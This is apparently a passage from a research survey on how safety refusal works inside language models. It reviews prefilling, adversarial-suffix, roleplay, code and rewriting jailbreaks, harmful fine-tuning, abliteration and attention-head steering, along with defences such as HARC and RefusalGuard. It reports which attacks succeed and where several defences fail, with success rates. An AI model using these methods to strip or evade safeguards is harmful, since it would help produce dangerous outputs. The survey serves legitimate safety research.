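The weak constraint failed when applied to every token, so the extra protection of the first five tokens made the difference. A moderate constraint on every token was almost as safe, though, and the main benefit of treating the opening separately was that the model could still learn its new task. The method also depended on gradually increasing the size of the updates at the start of training. Without this gradual increase, the attack success rate after harmful fine-tuning was 29.1%.

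Only someone who controls the training can use this defence. A company that fine-tunes models on its customers' data could impose the objective, and the team proposed it for that purpose. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can train with the ordinary loss instead.

The result is good evidence that these attacks need to change the opening of the response, but it doesn't show that the fault is at the third link of the chain. Keeping the opening probabilities fixed also discourages training from damaging whatever produces them, including the refusal signal, so the defence would work equally well if harmful fine-tuning normally acted on that signal.

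*No, of course I can!* (Kazdan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) showed that fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards even when a defence protects the opening tokens of its answers. Its measurements on Llama-3-8B suggest that plain harmful fine-tuning also affects more than the opening. Before training, the model gave a harmful answer 3.7% of the time when made to begin with a refusal. After training on thousands of openly harmful examples, it did so 78% of the time. Six updates may be enough to change how a model begins its answer, while longer training also changes whether it keeps refusing after it starts with a refusal.

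### Depth in newer models

Shallow refusal has persisted in models newer than Llama-2 and the first Gemma models. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested models by prefilling their answers with harmful text of different lengths. With 25 tokens prefilled, refusal rates on one set of harmful requests fell from about 100% to below 10% in several models, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 resisted longer prefills, but refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens.

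Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the models could still detect the harm. In a chat, a short formatting marker marks the start of the model's answer. When the team inserted this marker again in the middle of a harmful answer, well-aligned models often stopped and refused. For Claude Sonnet 4, this brought the refusal rate back above 95%, even 500 tokens into the answer. Safety training had taught the models to refuse just after that marker, so repeating it could trigger a refusal partway through an answer.

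A variant of the method reads the model's activations at the inserted marker instead of waiting for the model to refuse. It uses a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations, to tell harmful conversations from harmless ones. The probe was more than 99.5% accurate across model families, and it worked considerably better at the marker than at the latest token of the answer. With 500 harmful tokens in place, Gemma-2-9B refused at most 1.3% of requests on each of four test sets. A version trained on examples of recovery refused 47% to 61%, and the probe detected at least 99.7%.

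The probe also kept working after fine-tuning. After 1,000 training steps on harmless instructions, it still stopped more than 99% of harmful answers with 100 tokens of the answer in place. After training on harmful data, it caught about 90% for Gemma 2 and nearly all for Llama-2. If the model still represents the harm after it stops refusing, the failure must occur after recognition. But a probe can detect information that the model never uses, and a long harmful passage is easy to identify. The refusals that followed a second marker are better evidence because they show the model using the information.

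Any-depth alignment works as a defence only while the operator runs the model, because anyone with the weights can leave out the check. It also lets a few harmful tokens through before it stops an answer.

Lyu and colleagues question whether depth is the right goal. In tests on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B, harmful text introduced partway through a refusal turned the answer harmful more than 75% of the time. A model tends to continue a refusal once it has begun, and the same tendency leads it to continue a harmful passage wherever one occurs. On this view, the weakness lies in the fourth link as much as in the third, and protecting more of the opening only moves the weakness later in the answer.

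Changes to training can still make refusal deeper. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained three models of 8 to 9 billion weights with direct preference optimisation, starting from abliterated versions so the models had to relearn refusal. They sorted the training pairs by how close the model's own answer was to the safe one, then trained in three stages from easy to hard. Each stage used the previous stage's model as its reference. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same data in random order.

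They measured depth by how much less likely training had made each token of an unsafe answer:

δ(t) = log p_before(yₜ) − log p_after(yₜ).

The total of this suppression over the answer was about three times as large with staged training as with standard training. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0. The success rate of prefilling attacks fell from 41.6% to 29.1% for Llama-3-8B, from 60.0% to 23.5% for Qwen3-8B and from 34.2% to 15.3% for Yi-1.5-9B. Across five attacks, all using prompts or prefilling, the average success rate fell from 37.4% to 20.9%, while refusals of harmless prompts stayed near zero.

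An average suppression of 3.3 means that standard training had already made a typical late token about 27 times less likely (e^3.3), yet prefilling still worked on at least a third of requests. One explanation is that the figure is based on only one wording of each unsafe answer. A model can become much less likely to write that wording and still give the same information in other words.

The pattern is different in models that reason in writing before they answer. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reports a KL divergence from the base model that stays high throughout responses to safety prompts but low on general ones. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that writes an assessment of the conversation before deciding whether to help. Its divergence from an unaligned version was spread over the assessment, peaked near the token announcing the decision, and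 then faded. Training had moved the divergence later in the response, but it was still concentrated around one decision.

Models also differ in how widely refusal is spread across their layers, and this seems to be separate from how robust the refusal is. Nguyen and colleagues compared the strength of the refusal direction at each layer after different kinds of training. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, it peaked in the middle layers after plain supervised fine-tuning and after preference training, but rose gradually when the training answers included written reasoning. On 2,000 disguised harmful prompts, the Llama model trained with reasoning gave only slightly fewer harmful answers than the one trained without it (45.3% against 47.8%), and the difference for Qwen was negligible. The preference-trained models gave far fewer (21.8% for Llama and 18.8% for Qwen), although their refusal signal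 was concentrated in the middle layers.

### How the refusal direction could produce the opening words

The refusal direction and the opening tokens may be two views of one process, with the direction as a cause and the opening words as its effect. In the last layer the connection is simple. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the model gives each token v a raw score w_v·h, where h is the final residual stream and w_v is a fixed vector for that token. If something adds an amount a of the refusal direction r to h, the log-odds of "Sorry" against "Sure" change by

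a (w_Sorry − w_Sure)·r.

A change of 6.9 in log-odds turns even odds into 999 to 1. A single shift along the refusal direction could therefore produce the 0.001 in the earlier example and leave later tokens almost unchanged. A shift in an earlier layer affects the output less directly because the remaining layers process it first.

Some of the agreement between the two views comes from how researchers choose the direction. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025), for instance, picked the candidate whose removal most reduced the probability of typical refusal tokens at the start of the answer, and any direction chosen this way is bound to affect the opening.

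*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) examined which tokens a direction in Qwen3-1.7B promotes. The ten highest-scoring tokens were all forms of "as", the word the model usually uses to open a refusal. But the model was refusing because it lacked the knowledge to answer, and the standard difference-in-means method gave a different direction, so the parallel with safety refusals is only suggestive.

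*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) studied regions towards which a model's layers pull nearby activations. Along the refusal direction in Llama 3 8B Instruct, it found two such regions, one containing activations from refusals and the other activations from compliant answers. Researchers usually add a refusal direction at every token position, but moving the activation at a single position into the refusal region was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request. This fits the idea that the direction starts a refusal, which the model then completes because it tends to continue what it has begun.

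Restricting how an answer may begin is another way to study the link. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B a public set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. Each model received every question twice, once as an open question and once with the answer limited to a single letter. The models almost never refused when limited to a letter, even on questions that Llama usually refused in the open format. They also chose the right letter about as often on those questions as on the ones they never refused.

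In Llama, the restriction lowered the refusal signal as well as changing the output. For questions that the model usually refused, the cosine similarity between its activations and the refusal direction was 0.11 to 0.12 in the open format and under 0.04 in the letter format, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. Llama began 99.5% of its refusals on these questions with "I", compared with 1.7% of its other answers. Adding the letter instruction reduced the probability of that opening from about 0.5 to about 0.05.

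They then disabled the attention components that contributed most to choosing a letter. The probability of the right letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of "I" rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05, while disabling random components had almost no effect. Choosing a letter therefore seems to compete with refusal, although disabling these components restored only a small part of the refusal. In Qwen3-8B, the difference in the refusal signal was slight, and disabling the components did not restore refusal.

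Prefilling must defeat refusal differently. Activations at the end of a request depend only on earlier tokens, so supplying the opening of the answer can't lower the refusal signal there, where researchers usually measure it, though the signal may well weaken over the following tokens. In Llama, the single-letter format lowers that signal before the answer begins. Both methods get past the same opening words but interfere at different steps, so researchers can't tell from an unusual opening which step an attack has disrupted.

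## Measurements inside models under jailbreak prompts

To find out which step a jailbreak disrupts, researchers record a model's activations as it processes the prompt. If the strong common-cause hypothesis is right, a successful jailbreak should leave the activations with almost no component along the refusal direction, as abliteration does.

### What an adversarial suffix changes

Arditi and colleagues tested whether one adversarial suffix suppresses the refusal direction in Qwen 1.8B, the smallest model in their study. They ran the model on 128 harmful requests that it normally refused, each as written, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. At the last token before the answer, the activations pointed strongly along the refusal direction for the plain requests and for those with a random suffix. With the adversarial suffix, they looked much like the activations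 for harmless requests. The difference therefore came from the adversarial suffix's content and not merely from the extra text.

The team traced the drop to the attention heads, the parallel units that make up each layer's attention part. The eight heads that normally contributed most to the refusal direction drew mainly on the request, but with the adversarial suffix added, they drew on the suffix instead and contributed much less. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) found that this diversion was stronger for suffixes that work on more requests. Suppressing it made the attacks less effective with little loss of the model's ability, so the diversion probably helps the attacks work.

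But suffixes seem to do more than abliteration does. When Arditi and colleagues tested Llama-2 with Meta's default system prompt, abliteration succeeded on 22.6% of requests in the 7B model, 6.9% in the 13B and 4.4% in the 70B. Suffixes optimised separately for each request succeeded on 34.5%, 28.0% and 36.0% in the unedited models. An attack that only shrank the component along the refusal direction could hardly beat an edit that sets it to zero. The suffixes may push the component below zero or, as well as shrinking it, strengthen something else that favours compliance.

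*JailbreakLens* (2024) supports the second possibility. Every jailbreak strategy it tested weakened the components that promote refusal and strengthened those that promote an affirmative answer, though to different degrees. This is the best evidence that many jailbreaks share a mechanism, but only the weakening of refusal resembles abliteration.

### Separating harmfulness from refusal

Arditi and colleagues noted that their result seemed to conflict with earlier work, which had found that adversarial suffixes hardly changed a model's representation of harm. Both results can be right if harmfulness and refusal are different signals. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they are in Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B.

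Zhao and colleagues compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last formatting token before the answer. The model has processed the whole request by either point, but removing the formatting tokens lowered Llama-3's refusal rate on harmful requests from 96.0% to 58.9%.

At each position, the team averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless ones that it accepted. If these averages are μ₁ and μ₂, the score

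s = cos(h, μ₁) − cos(h, μ₂)

is positive when an activation h is more like the first group. The two groups differ in both harmfulness and outcome, so the informative cases were the model's mistakes: harmful requests it accepted and harmless ones it refused. At the end of the request, these mostly resembled other requests of the same harmfulness. After the formatting tokens, they resembled other requests with the same outcome. The difference in means therefore gives a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second.

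Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can make a model refuse. In Llama-3, adding the harmfulness direction made the model refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction up to 100%. To tell the two directions apart, Zhao and colleagues asked the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no, so that recognising harm and refusing would lead to different words.

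For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. The refusal direction may partly promote negative words, so the test gives better evidence of how the directions differ than of what the refusal direction means. It does show that a model can lose its refusal signal and still judge a request harmful.

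The team then applied both scores to successful jailbreaks of three kinds: adversarial suffixes, persuasive rewording and ready-made prompt templates. Suffixes and templates generally made the refusal score negative. Whether the harmfulness score stayed positive depended on the attack and the model, as this table shows.

| Model | Suffixes still scored as harmful | Persuasion still scored as harmful | Templates still scored as harmful |
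|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 100.0% | 41.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama-3 8B | 91.0% | 65.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 100.0% | 75.0% | 53.5% |

Suffixes therefore mostly disrupt the step where recognition of harm turns into a refusal signal. Persuasion often disrupts recognition itself, most of all in Llama-2, where more than half of the successful persuasion prompts no longer registered as harmful. Templates left recognition intact in the Llama models but removed it in almost half of the Qwen2 cases.

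### Roleplay with matched harmless requests

A template might register as harmful because of its own wording, whatever request it contains. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, controlled for this by pairing each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, then putting both in the same roleplay text. Let r be the average difference between harmful and harmless activations without the roleplay, and δ the same difference with it. The fraction that survives along the original direction is

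ρ = (δ·r) / |r|².

A value of 1 means that the roleplay left the contrast at full strength, and 0 means that none of it remains along r.

In three model families, roleplay prompts that overcame a refusal left this contrast strong at the request but weakened it at the formatting tokens just before the answer. Where the team could compare requests that the model now accepted with those it still refused, the contrast before the answer was weaker for the accepted ones. This again points to the second link.

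The roleplay texts had three parts: a persona, a scenario and closing instructions. Chowdhury and colleagues tested all eight ways of including or omitting them and found that the effect of each part depended on which others were present. A part that had little effect alone could have a large effect in combination, so even a single family of jailbreaks may not work because of any one part.

### Persona, rewriting and code

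*HARC* measured the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B under three kinds of successful jailbreak. In Llama, the persona attack suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal in place, as the suffixes had done. The code-based attack, which disguises a request as a programming task, suppressed both signals, so the model represented its prompts as almost harmless.

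In Llama, the rewriting attack, in which a second model repeatedly rephrases the request, had the opposite effect to the persona attack. The harmfulness signal became negative while the refusal signal stayed active, yet the model complied. In Qwen, both attacks left moderate to high levels of both signals. The paper's summary that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction therefore doesn't fit all of its measurements.

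The team also measured activations during the answer, using directions computed from the text of answers instead of requests. Harmful answers obtained by persona and rewriting attacks scored high for both harmfulness and refusal, even when the prompt had not. Answers to the code-based attack scored lower but were still distinct from harmless ones. These scores are probably somewhat inflated because the team measured each attack at the token where its score peaked. Still, a refusal signal seems to appear during these answers without stopping them. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that models could detect harm partway through an answer while continuing it.

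HARC is also the name of a defence that trains the model to activate both directions together. For a harmful request, let p be the cosine similarity to the harmfulness direction at the end of the request, and q the similarity to the refusal direction after the formatting tokens. The training penalty is

max(0, m − p) + max(0, m − q),

where m is the target level. If m = 0.5, p = 0.6 and q = 0.1, the penalty is 0 + 0.4, and all the pressure is on the refusal signal. For harmless requests, the penalty applies to positive values of p and q instead. A similar penalty covers the first part of the answer, and two further terms teach explicit refusals and keep answers to harmless requests close to the original model's. Because p and q have separate terms, the penalty raises both signals without directly making one depend on the other.

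The team tested the result on four attacks. The scores below are a judge's average harmfulness ratings, rescaled to 0–1, not the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B, before and after | Qwen-2.5-7B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | 0.470 → 0.060 | 0.748 → 0.140 |
| Persuasion | 0.655 → 0.010 | 0.728 → 0.040 |
| Nested fiction | 0.245 → 0.010 | 0.637 → 0.010 |
| Code | 0.350 → 0.290 | 0.417 → 0.340 |

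Refusals of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts also fell, from 10.9% to 3.5% in Llama and from 9.1% to 2.6% in Qwen. Part of the improvement came from ordinary refusal training. With only the two coupling penalties removed, the average score over the rewriting, persuasion and code attacks was 0.233 in Llama and 0.400 in Qwen. Including the penalties roughly halved those scores, to 0.120 and 0.173.

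The code-based attack kept most of its strength, and its activations stayed close to those for harmless prompts after training. The team blames weak training gradients for activations at right angles to both directions. However, the gradient of a cosine similarity p with respect to an activation h has size

√(1 − p²) / |h|,

which is greatest at right angles. A likelier explanation is that the training requests did not teach the model to recognise harm written as code. In the 70-billion-weight version of Llama, the method cut the code attack's score from 0.688 to 0.242, a larger improvement than in the small model.

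The team measured how the persona attack affected activations but didn't report whether the defence stopped it. They also didn't test adversarial suffixes or prompts designed to get around the defence. Harmful fine-tuning on about 160 examples returned the Llama model to its original level of harmfulness. Strengthening the link between recognition and refusal, as a defence against prompts, therefore did little to protect the model from changes to its weights.

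### Attention heads in small and large models

A jailbreak may suppress some sources of the refusal signal and leave others active. In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) measured how much each attention head in Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B contributed to the refusal direction. They used only pairs in which the model refused a plain request but answered a jailbroken version of it. About 10,000 attempts with suffixes, rewriting and other methods yielded 378 such pairs for Llama-2 and 176 for Llama-3.

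Among the 416 attention heads analysed in Llama-3, jailbreaks clearly suppressed 21, mostly in early layers, and strengthened 17, mostly in middle layers. Another 80 distinguished harmful from harmless requests about equally well with or without a jailbreak. Llama-2 showed a similar pattern. The suppressed and strengthened heads responded alike to the words of the request itself, but the text added by the attack lowered the suppressed heads' responses by about 1.5 standard deviations and raised the strengthened heads' responses by about as much.

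To test whether the suppressed heads mattered, Yin and colleagues shifted these heads' outputs away from refusal while the models processed plain harmful requests. Shifting eight heads raised the attack success rate from about zero to 95.0% in Llama-3 and 81.6% in Llama-2, while shifting about 20 random heads gave only 4.0% and 10.2%. The size of the shift was fixed in advance and didn't match what each jailbreak had done, so the experiment shows that suppressing these heads is enough to cause compliance but, as the team acknowledges, not that real jailbreaks need to suppress them.

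In Llama-3 70B, the same intervention on eight heads barely changed the rate, which was about 7% with it and 6% without. Intervening on twenty heads raised the rate to 76%, and on forty to 97%. Forty is 2.3% of the 1,728 heads analysed in the large model, close to the 1.9% (eight of 416) in the small one, so the higher count doesn't by itself show that the larger model's mechanism is much sturdier.

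The evidence from the large model also rests on fewer examples, with 40 successful jailbreaks used to classify the heads and 50 requests used to test the intervention. Fewer than 0.5% of jailbreak attempts succeeded on it, compared with 1.8% on the 8-billion-parameter version. Yet *HARC* found that rewriting attacks were more harmful on Llama-3.1 70B than on the 8-billion-parameter version (0.785 against 0.470), so size alone doesn't reliably make a model harder to jailbreak.

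Under jailbreak prompts, refusal-related activity in the middle layers fell to 56% of its normal strength in Llama-2 and 72% in Llama-3. These percentages are based on absolute values, so they include activity that opposes refusal as well as activity that promotes it, and the net refusal signal may have fallen further. Abliteration would have removed the component along the refusal direction at every layer.

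### How many jailbreak families fit

Adversarial suffixes and persona or roleplay attacks fit the refusal-direction account best, because they usually weaken the refusal signal while leaving recognition of harm intact. The persona attack on Qwen-2.5-7B is a partial exception. Templates fit well in the Llama models and less well in Qwen2. Code-based attacks and many persuasion attacks also produce a low refusal signal, but recognition of harm has already failed in these cases, which is enough to explain the low signal.

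Jailbreaks that rewrite the request fit the shared-weakness explanation worst, since Llama complied with them while its refusal signal was active. A case study in *NeuroBreak* (2025), which presents a tool for examining jailbreaks inside models, offers a little independent support for treating them separately, though it relies on one expert's analysis. The expert found that some attack families made the model fail through a shared mechanism, while rewritten requests worked through a different one.

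On this evidence, roughly half the families fit the strong hypothesis at least in part, which is too few to support it. The weak hypothesis is easier to defend, because these attacks can interrupt different steps of the same process.

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), however, conclude in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* that different jailbreaks exploit different features of a prompt. They applied 35 jailbreak methods to 300 harmful requests and trained probes on the activations of five open models, with 3 to 8 billion weights, to predict which attempts would succeed. The probes were right at least 70% of the time on methods included in their training, and over 80% of the time in three of the models. On a method left out of training, their accuracy was often below chance, except in the Mistral model.

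The result does not fully support that conclusion. Success rates varied widely between methods, with a median of 4% and a maximum of 40% in Llama-3.1-8B. A probe could therefore predict success by detecting which method was used, and it would then fail on a new method even if all the methods had the same effect on refusal.

### Cause or consequence

A weak refusal signal in a jailbroken model does not by itself show that the jailbreak worked by weakening that signal. The activation at the last token before the answer determines the model's first word, so it must reflect whether the model is about to say "Sorry" or "Sure". Anything that makes "Sure" more likely can therefore lower the projection onto the refusal direction at that token. Zhao and colleagues point out that jailbreak prompts may resemble harmless ones at that token simply because the model accepts both.

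A better test is to restore about as much of the signal as the jailbreak removed. This should make the model refuse again if losing the signal caused it to comply, and should change little if the loss was only a side effect.

Chowdhury and colleagues came close to this test. On requests they had not used to design the intervention, they reversed the average change that one part of the roleplay had made to the activations just before the answer. In other runs, they replaced these activations with ones from the same request without that part. Reversing selected changes restored refusal, and the team checked separately whether the model still helped with the matched harmless requests. This is good evidence that the jailbreak acts through the activations just before the answer, but weaker evidence about the refusal direction, because both the average change and the replacement activations contain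 other information.

Prefilling is a clear case of the opposite order, in which the attacker's opening words come first and cause the loss of the refusal state. It leaves the activations at the request unchanged. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) found that a probe detected harm as strongly in requests where prefilling had produced compliance as in those the model refused. Inserting activations from the model's own refusals into the answer brought refusal back up to 74% on new requests, so the answer had lost a refusal state that could still have stopped it.

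## Measurements inside models after fine-tuning or abliteration

A jailbreak does not change the weights, so researchers can compare activations with and without it on the same scale. Fine-tuning and abliteration do change the weights, and a direction that carried the refusal signal beforehand may no longer carry it afterwards. Researchers can measure the altered model's activations along the original refusal direction, or recompute the direction in the altered model to see how far it has moved. If the signal along the original direction is weak, the model may have lost it or may now carry it in another direction.

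### Equal harm from different internal changes

In 2024, Leong and colleagues asked whether two kinds of fine-tuning break refusal in the same way. They trained one copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten harmful requests paired with compliant answers, and another on ten examples that gave the model a new identity and taught it to begin its answers by introducing itself. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, GPT-4 rated both models' answers at about 4.5 and the original model's at close to 1.

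The team first used activation patching to trace how the original model refuses. They wrote pairs of harmful and harmless requests that differed in as few words as possible, then ran the model on the harmless request with one activation copied from its run on the harmful one. If this made the model favour "Sorry" over "Sure" as its first word, the copied activation carried information that leads to refusal. That information passed from the harmful words to the formatting tokens at around the tenth layer and reached the last token before the answer at around the fourteenth. Later layers turned it into a refusal signal.

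Next, they tested whether the signal survived fine-tuning. They computed a difference-in-means direction d at each layer of the original model. Their probe gave an activation x the score

p = σ(d·x),

where σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. They applied this probe to the fine-tuned models without refitting it. After training on explicitly harmful examples, it still worked well in the middle layers but became much less accurate after about the nineteenth. After the identity training, it worked about as well as in the original model at every layer.

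The explicit examples therefore seem to have damaged the second link of the chain, where recognition of harm turns into a refusal signal, while the identity examples left the first two links largely intact. Explicit training also moved the activations much further for harmful requests than for harmless ones, while identity training moved them about equally for both.

Explicit training lowered the raw scores of typical refusal openings by 7.0 on average, and identity training lowered them by 3.9. Drops of these sizes cut a token's odds, relative to a token whose score stayed the same, by factors of about 1,100 and 50. The scores of typical compliant openings rose by about 4 in both models, mostly because of the MLP in the last layer. After explicit training, MLPs in roughly the layers where the harm signal weakened also began to suppress refusal words.

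Both models also failed at the last step, continuing to refuse once an answer had opened with a refusal. When the team forced the first 50 tokens of an answer to be a refusal, each model still produced about half as many unsafe answers as it did without the forced opening. The identity-trained model generally did worse on this test, although its harm signal was intact.

Two forms of fine-tuning can thus make one model about equally harmful through different internal changes. This is evidence against the strong common-cause hypothesis, even without considering abliteration. However, it comes from a single model with 7 billion weights, and Leong and colleagues' probe could not detect a signal that had moved to a new direction.

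### What survives in the fine-tuned model

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, ran a similar probe test on six models from four families, each with 7 to 14 billion weights, and repeated each training run three times. After training on 100 harmful examples, the models refused at most 6% of harmful requests. The team then applied probes from the original models to the fine-tuned ones and measured the probes' performance in two ways.

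The first measure was the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing. It ranged from 0.75 to 0.995 across 72 measurements, so harmful prompts still mostly scored higher. The second measure was the probe's accuracy at its original cut-off, which was 60% or less in 49 of the 72 cases.

The two results are consistent if all the scores have shifted. Suppose harmful prompts used to score 8 and harmless ones 2, with a cut-off of 5. If training lowers every score by 5, harmful prompts now score 3 and harmless ones −3. Every harmful prompt still scores higher than every harmless one, but all of them fall below the cut-off. A later layer that responds only above a fixed level would stop responding for the same reason, although the experiment does not show that later layers work this way.

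Lee and colleagues also showed why a successful probe is weak evidence that the safety mechanism has survived. Probes on base models, which had no safety training, ranked the prompts almost as well (0.907 to 0.944) as probes on aligned models (0.946 to 0.976). A classifier that only counted each prompt's words scored about 0.84. Much of what the probe detects therefore comes from pretraining or from the prompts' vocabulary.

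Fine-tuning on harmless data can leave more than recognition intact. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found that 100 harmless examples could raise attack success from near zero to as much as 85.7%. To see how the model reached its first word, they used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to activations from earlier layers. At each layer, they calculated the margin

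m = (highest score of any refusal word) − (highest score of any compliance word).

In the aligned model, the scores of refusal words rose above those of compliance words near the output. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the scores of refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but those of compliance words rose earlier and ended higher. The refusal signal was therefore still present but weaker than the compliance signal, whereas abliteration removes the refusal signal itself.

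Guo and colleagues then replaced activations in the fine-tuned model with the aligned model's and concluded that the switch from refusal to compliance happens mainly in the last layer. This experiment adds little, because the model's first word depends only on the activation that leaves the last layer, so replacing that activation is almost certain to restore the original choice. The logit-lens result is more informative. They also found that starting the answer with a fixed refusal phrase could cut attack success by 50% without further training, which supports the logit-lens result and fits the evidence that fine-tuning acts strongly on the opening tokens.

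### How far the refusal direction moves

In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) measured how the refusal direction changes during harmless training. They trained chat versions of Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B on about 6,700 reasoning problems and 10,000 everyday instructions. At several points during training, they recomputed the difference-in-means direction and measured its cosine similarity to the original.

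The direction moved in all three models, fastest during the first pass through the data. In the Llama models, the drift generally increased with depth. In Qwen2, it was greatest in the middle layers but also substantial near the output.

*RefusalGuard* starts from a cone of refusal directions in the original Llama-3.1-8B, like those found by Wollschläger and colleagues, and tracks how the cone changes during training on ten harmful examples. The original weights stay fixed during this training, which updates only small added modules that edit the activations.

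| Measurement | Before training | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Size of activations' component in the original refusal subspace | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Cosine between activations and that component | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| Drift of the recomputed subspace (0 = none) | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Share of the training update inside the original subspace | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| Attack success rate | 7% | 41% |

The first two rows are nearly the same finding. If P projects an activation h onto the subspace, the cosine between h and Ph is |Ph| / |h|, so it must fall when the component Ph shrinks and the length of h stays the same. The fourth row is more striking because the subspace has only four of 4,096 dimensions, so an update in a random direction would have only about 3% of its length inside it (√(4/4096) ≈ 0.03). Training evidently acted on these directions far more than chance would predict.

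However, the subspace may contain more than refusal. A cosine of 0.91 implies that the four directions account for 83% of an activation's squared length (0.91² ≈ 0.83), which is a lot for a signal that concerns only refusal. The paper also reports that activity became concentrated in one of the four directions, with the largest share rising from 0.31 to 0.53. That result is less reliable because the paper's reported entropies for the same distributions are higher than those shares allow.

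After this training, about two thirds of the component remained, yet 41% of attacks succeeded. Abliteration would have removed all of it. If refusal depended only on the component's size, either the model would have to be very sensitive to a partial loss, or its threshold for refusing must also have changed.

### Holding the geometry in place

Drift and loss of refusal could occur together without one causing the other. Preventing the drift is a better test. Du and colleagues did this with an extra term in the training loss. Let z₀ be an activation's component along the original refusal direction r before training, and zₜ = r·hₜ the same component at training step t. The new loss is

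ordinary loss + α Σ |zₜ − z₀|,

summed over layers and answer tokens, where α sets the strength of the constraint. In one version, the team applied a moderate constraint throughout. In another, they applied a strong one at the beginning, when the direction moved fastest, and then trained without it. They also tried adding 1,000 safety examples to the data.

The table gives Llama-2's average harmfulness, on a scale from 1 to 5, across two sets of direct requests and four kinds of jailbreak. The original model scored 1.20.

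| Training method | Harmless data | Same data plus 100 harmful examples |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 3.33 | 3.76 |
| Moderate constraint throughout | 2.06 | 3.63 |
| Strong constraint at the start | 1.39 | 2.29 |
| Safety examples, no constraint | 2.51 | 3.10 |
| Strong constraint at the start and safety examples | 1.44 | 1.61 |

With harmless data, holding the component steady preserved much of the model's safety. The constraints also helped in the other two models, though much less in Llama-3, where the moderate constraint lowered the score only from 3.73 to 3.16. When the data included harmful examples, the moderate constraint had almost no effect in Llama-2. The early constraint still helped, but the score came close to its original level only when the team added safety examples, which teach refusal directly.

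A possible reason for the weak result is that the constraint preserves the signal but not its connection to refusal, which training can still break. The team measured the direction's drift only under harmless training, so it is also unclear how well the constraint limited drift when the data included harmful examples.

The averages hide a difference between direct requests and jailbreak prompts. After unconstrained training on harmless data, Llama-2's harmfulness on two sets of direct requests rose only to 2.02 and 1.74. On one set of jailbreak prompts it rose from 1.01 to 4.29, and on another from 1.05 to 4.49. The model could still refuse many direct requests but had become much easier to jailbreak. One would expect this if fine-tuning and jailbreaks both reduce the same margin of safety, each by part of the amount needed to make the model comply. It would also happen if they weakened different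 parts of the process that leads to refusal, since a model with one weakened part is less able to withstand damage to another.

*RefusalGuard* reports much greater success in holding the geometry fixed. Its penalty applies to the change δ that an added module makes to an activation:

λ |Pδ|²,

where P projects onto the original refusal subspace and λ sets the penalty's strength. Changes at right angles to the subspace cost nothing. In tests on five models of 2 to 14 billion weights, ordinary fine-tuning on ten harmful examples led to attack success rates of 67.5% to 79%, depending on the model and the benchmark. With the penalised modules, the rates stayed below 7%.

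This comparison overstates the effect of the penalty, because the two methods also train different parts of the model. A fairer test varies only λ. In Llama-3.1-8B, attack success was 41% with no penalty, 12% with λ = 0.1 and 7% with λ = 0.5, which matches the rate before training. Across the same three settings, a measure of general ability fell from 0.781 to 0.772 and then to 0.749. Within this method, the penalty is therefore the main reason that refusal survives training.

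The method also preserved refusal under harmless training. After ordinary fine-tuning on school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B had an attack success rate of 36% on one benchmark and a mathematics accuracy of 81.0%. With the penalty, attack success was 3.5% and accuracy was 79.3%. Results were similar for training on medical questions and general instructions.

For the protected Llama model after harmful training, the paper reports a 0.85% attack success rate and 99.15% refusals on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, but it also reports that 21% of the answers received the highest or nearly the highest harmfulness rating. These figures can't all be right if they describe the same answers on the usual scale. Attack success still falls as λ increases, which suggests that changes inside the subspace contribute to the loss of refusal, but it is uncertain how much safety the protection preserves.

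### Three attacks from the same starting models

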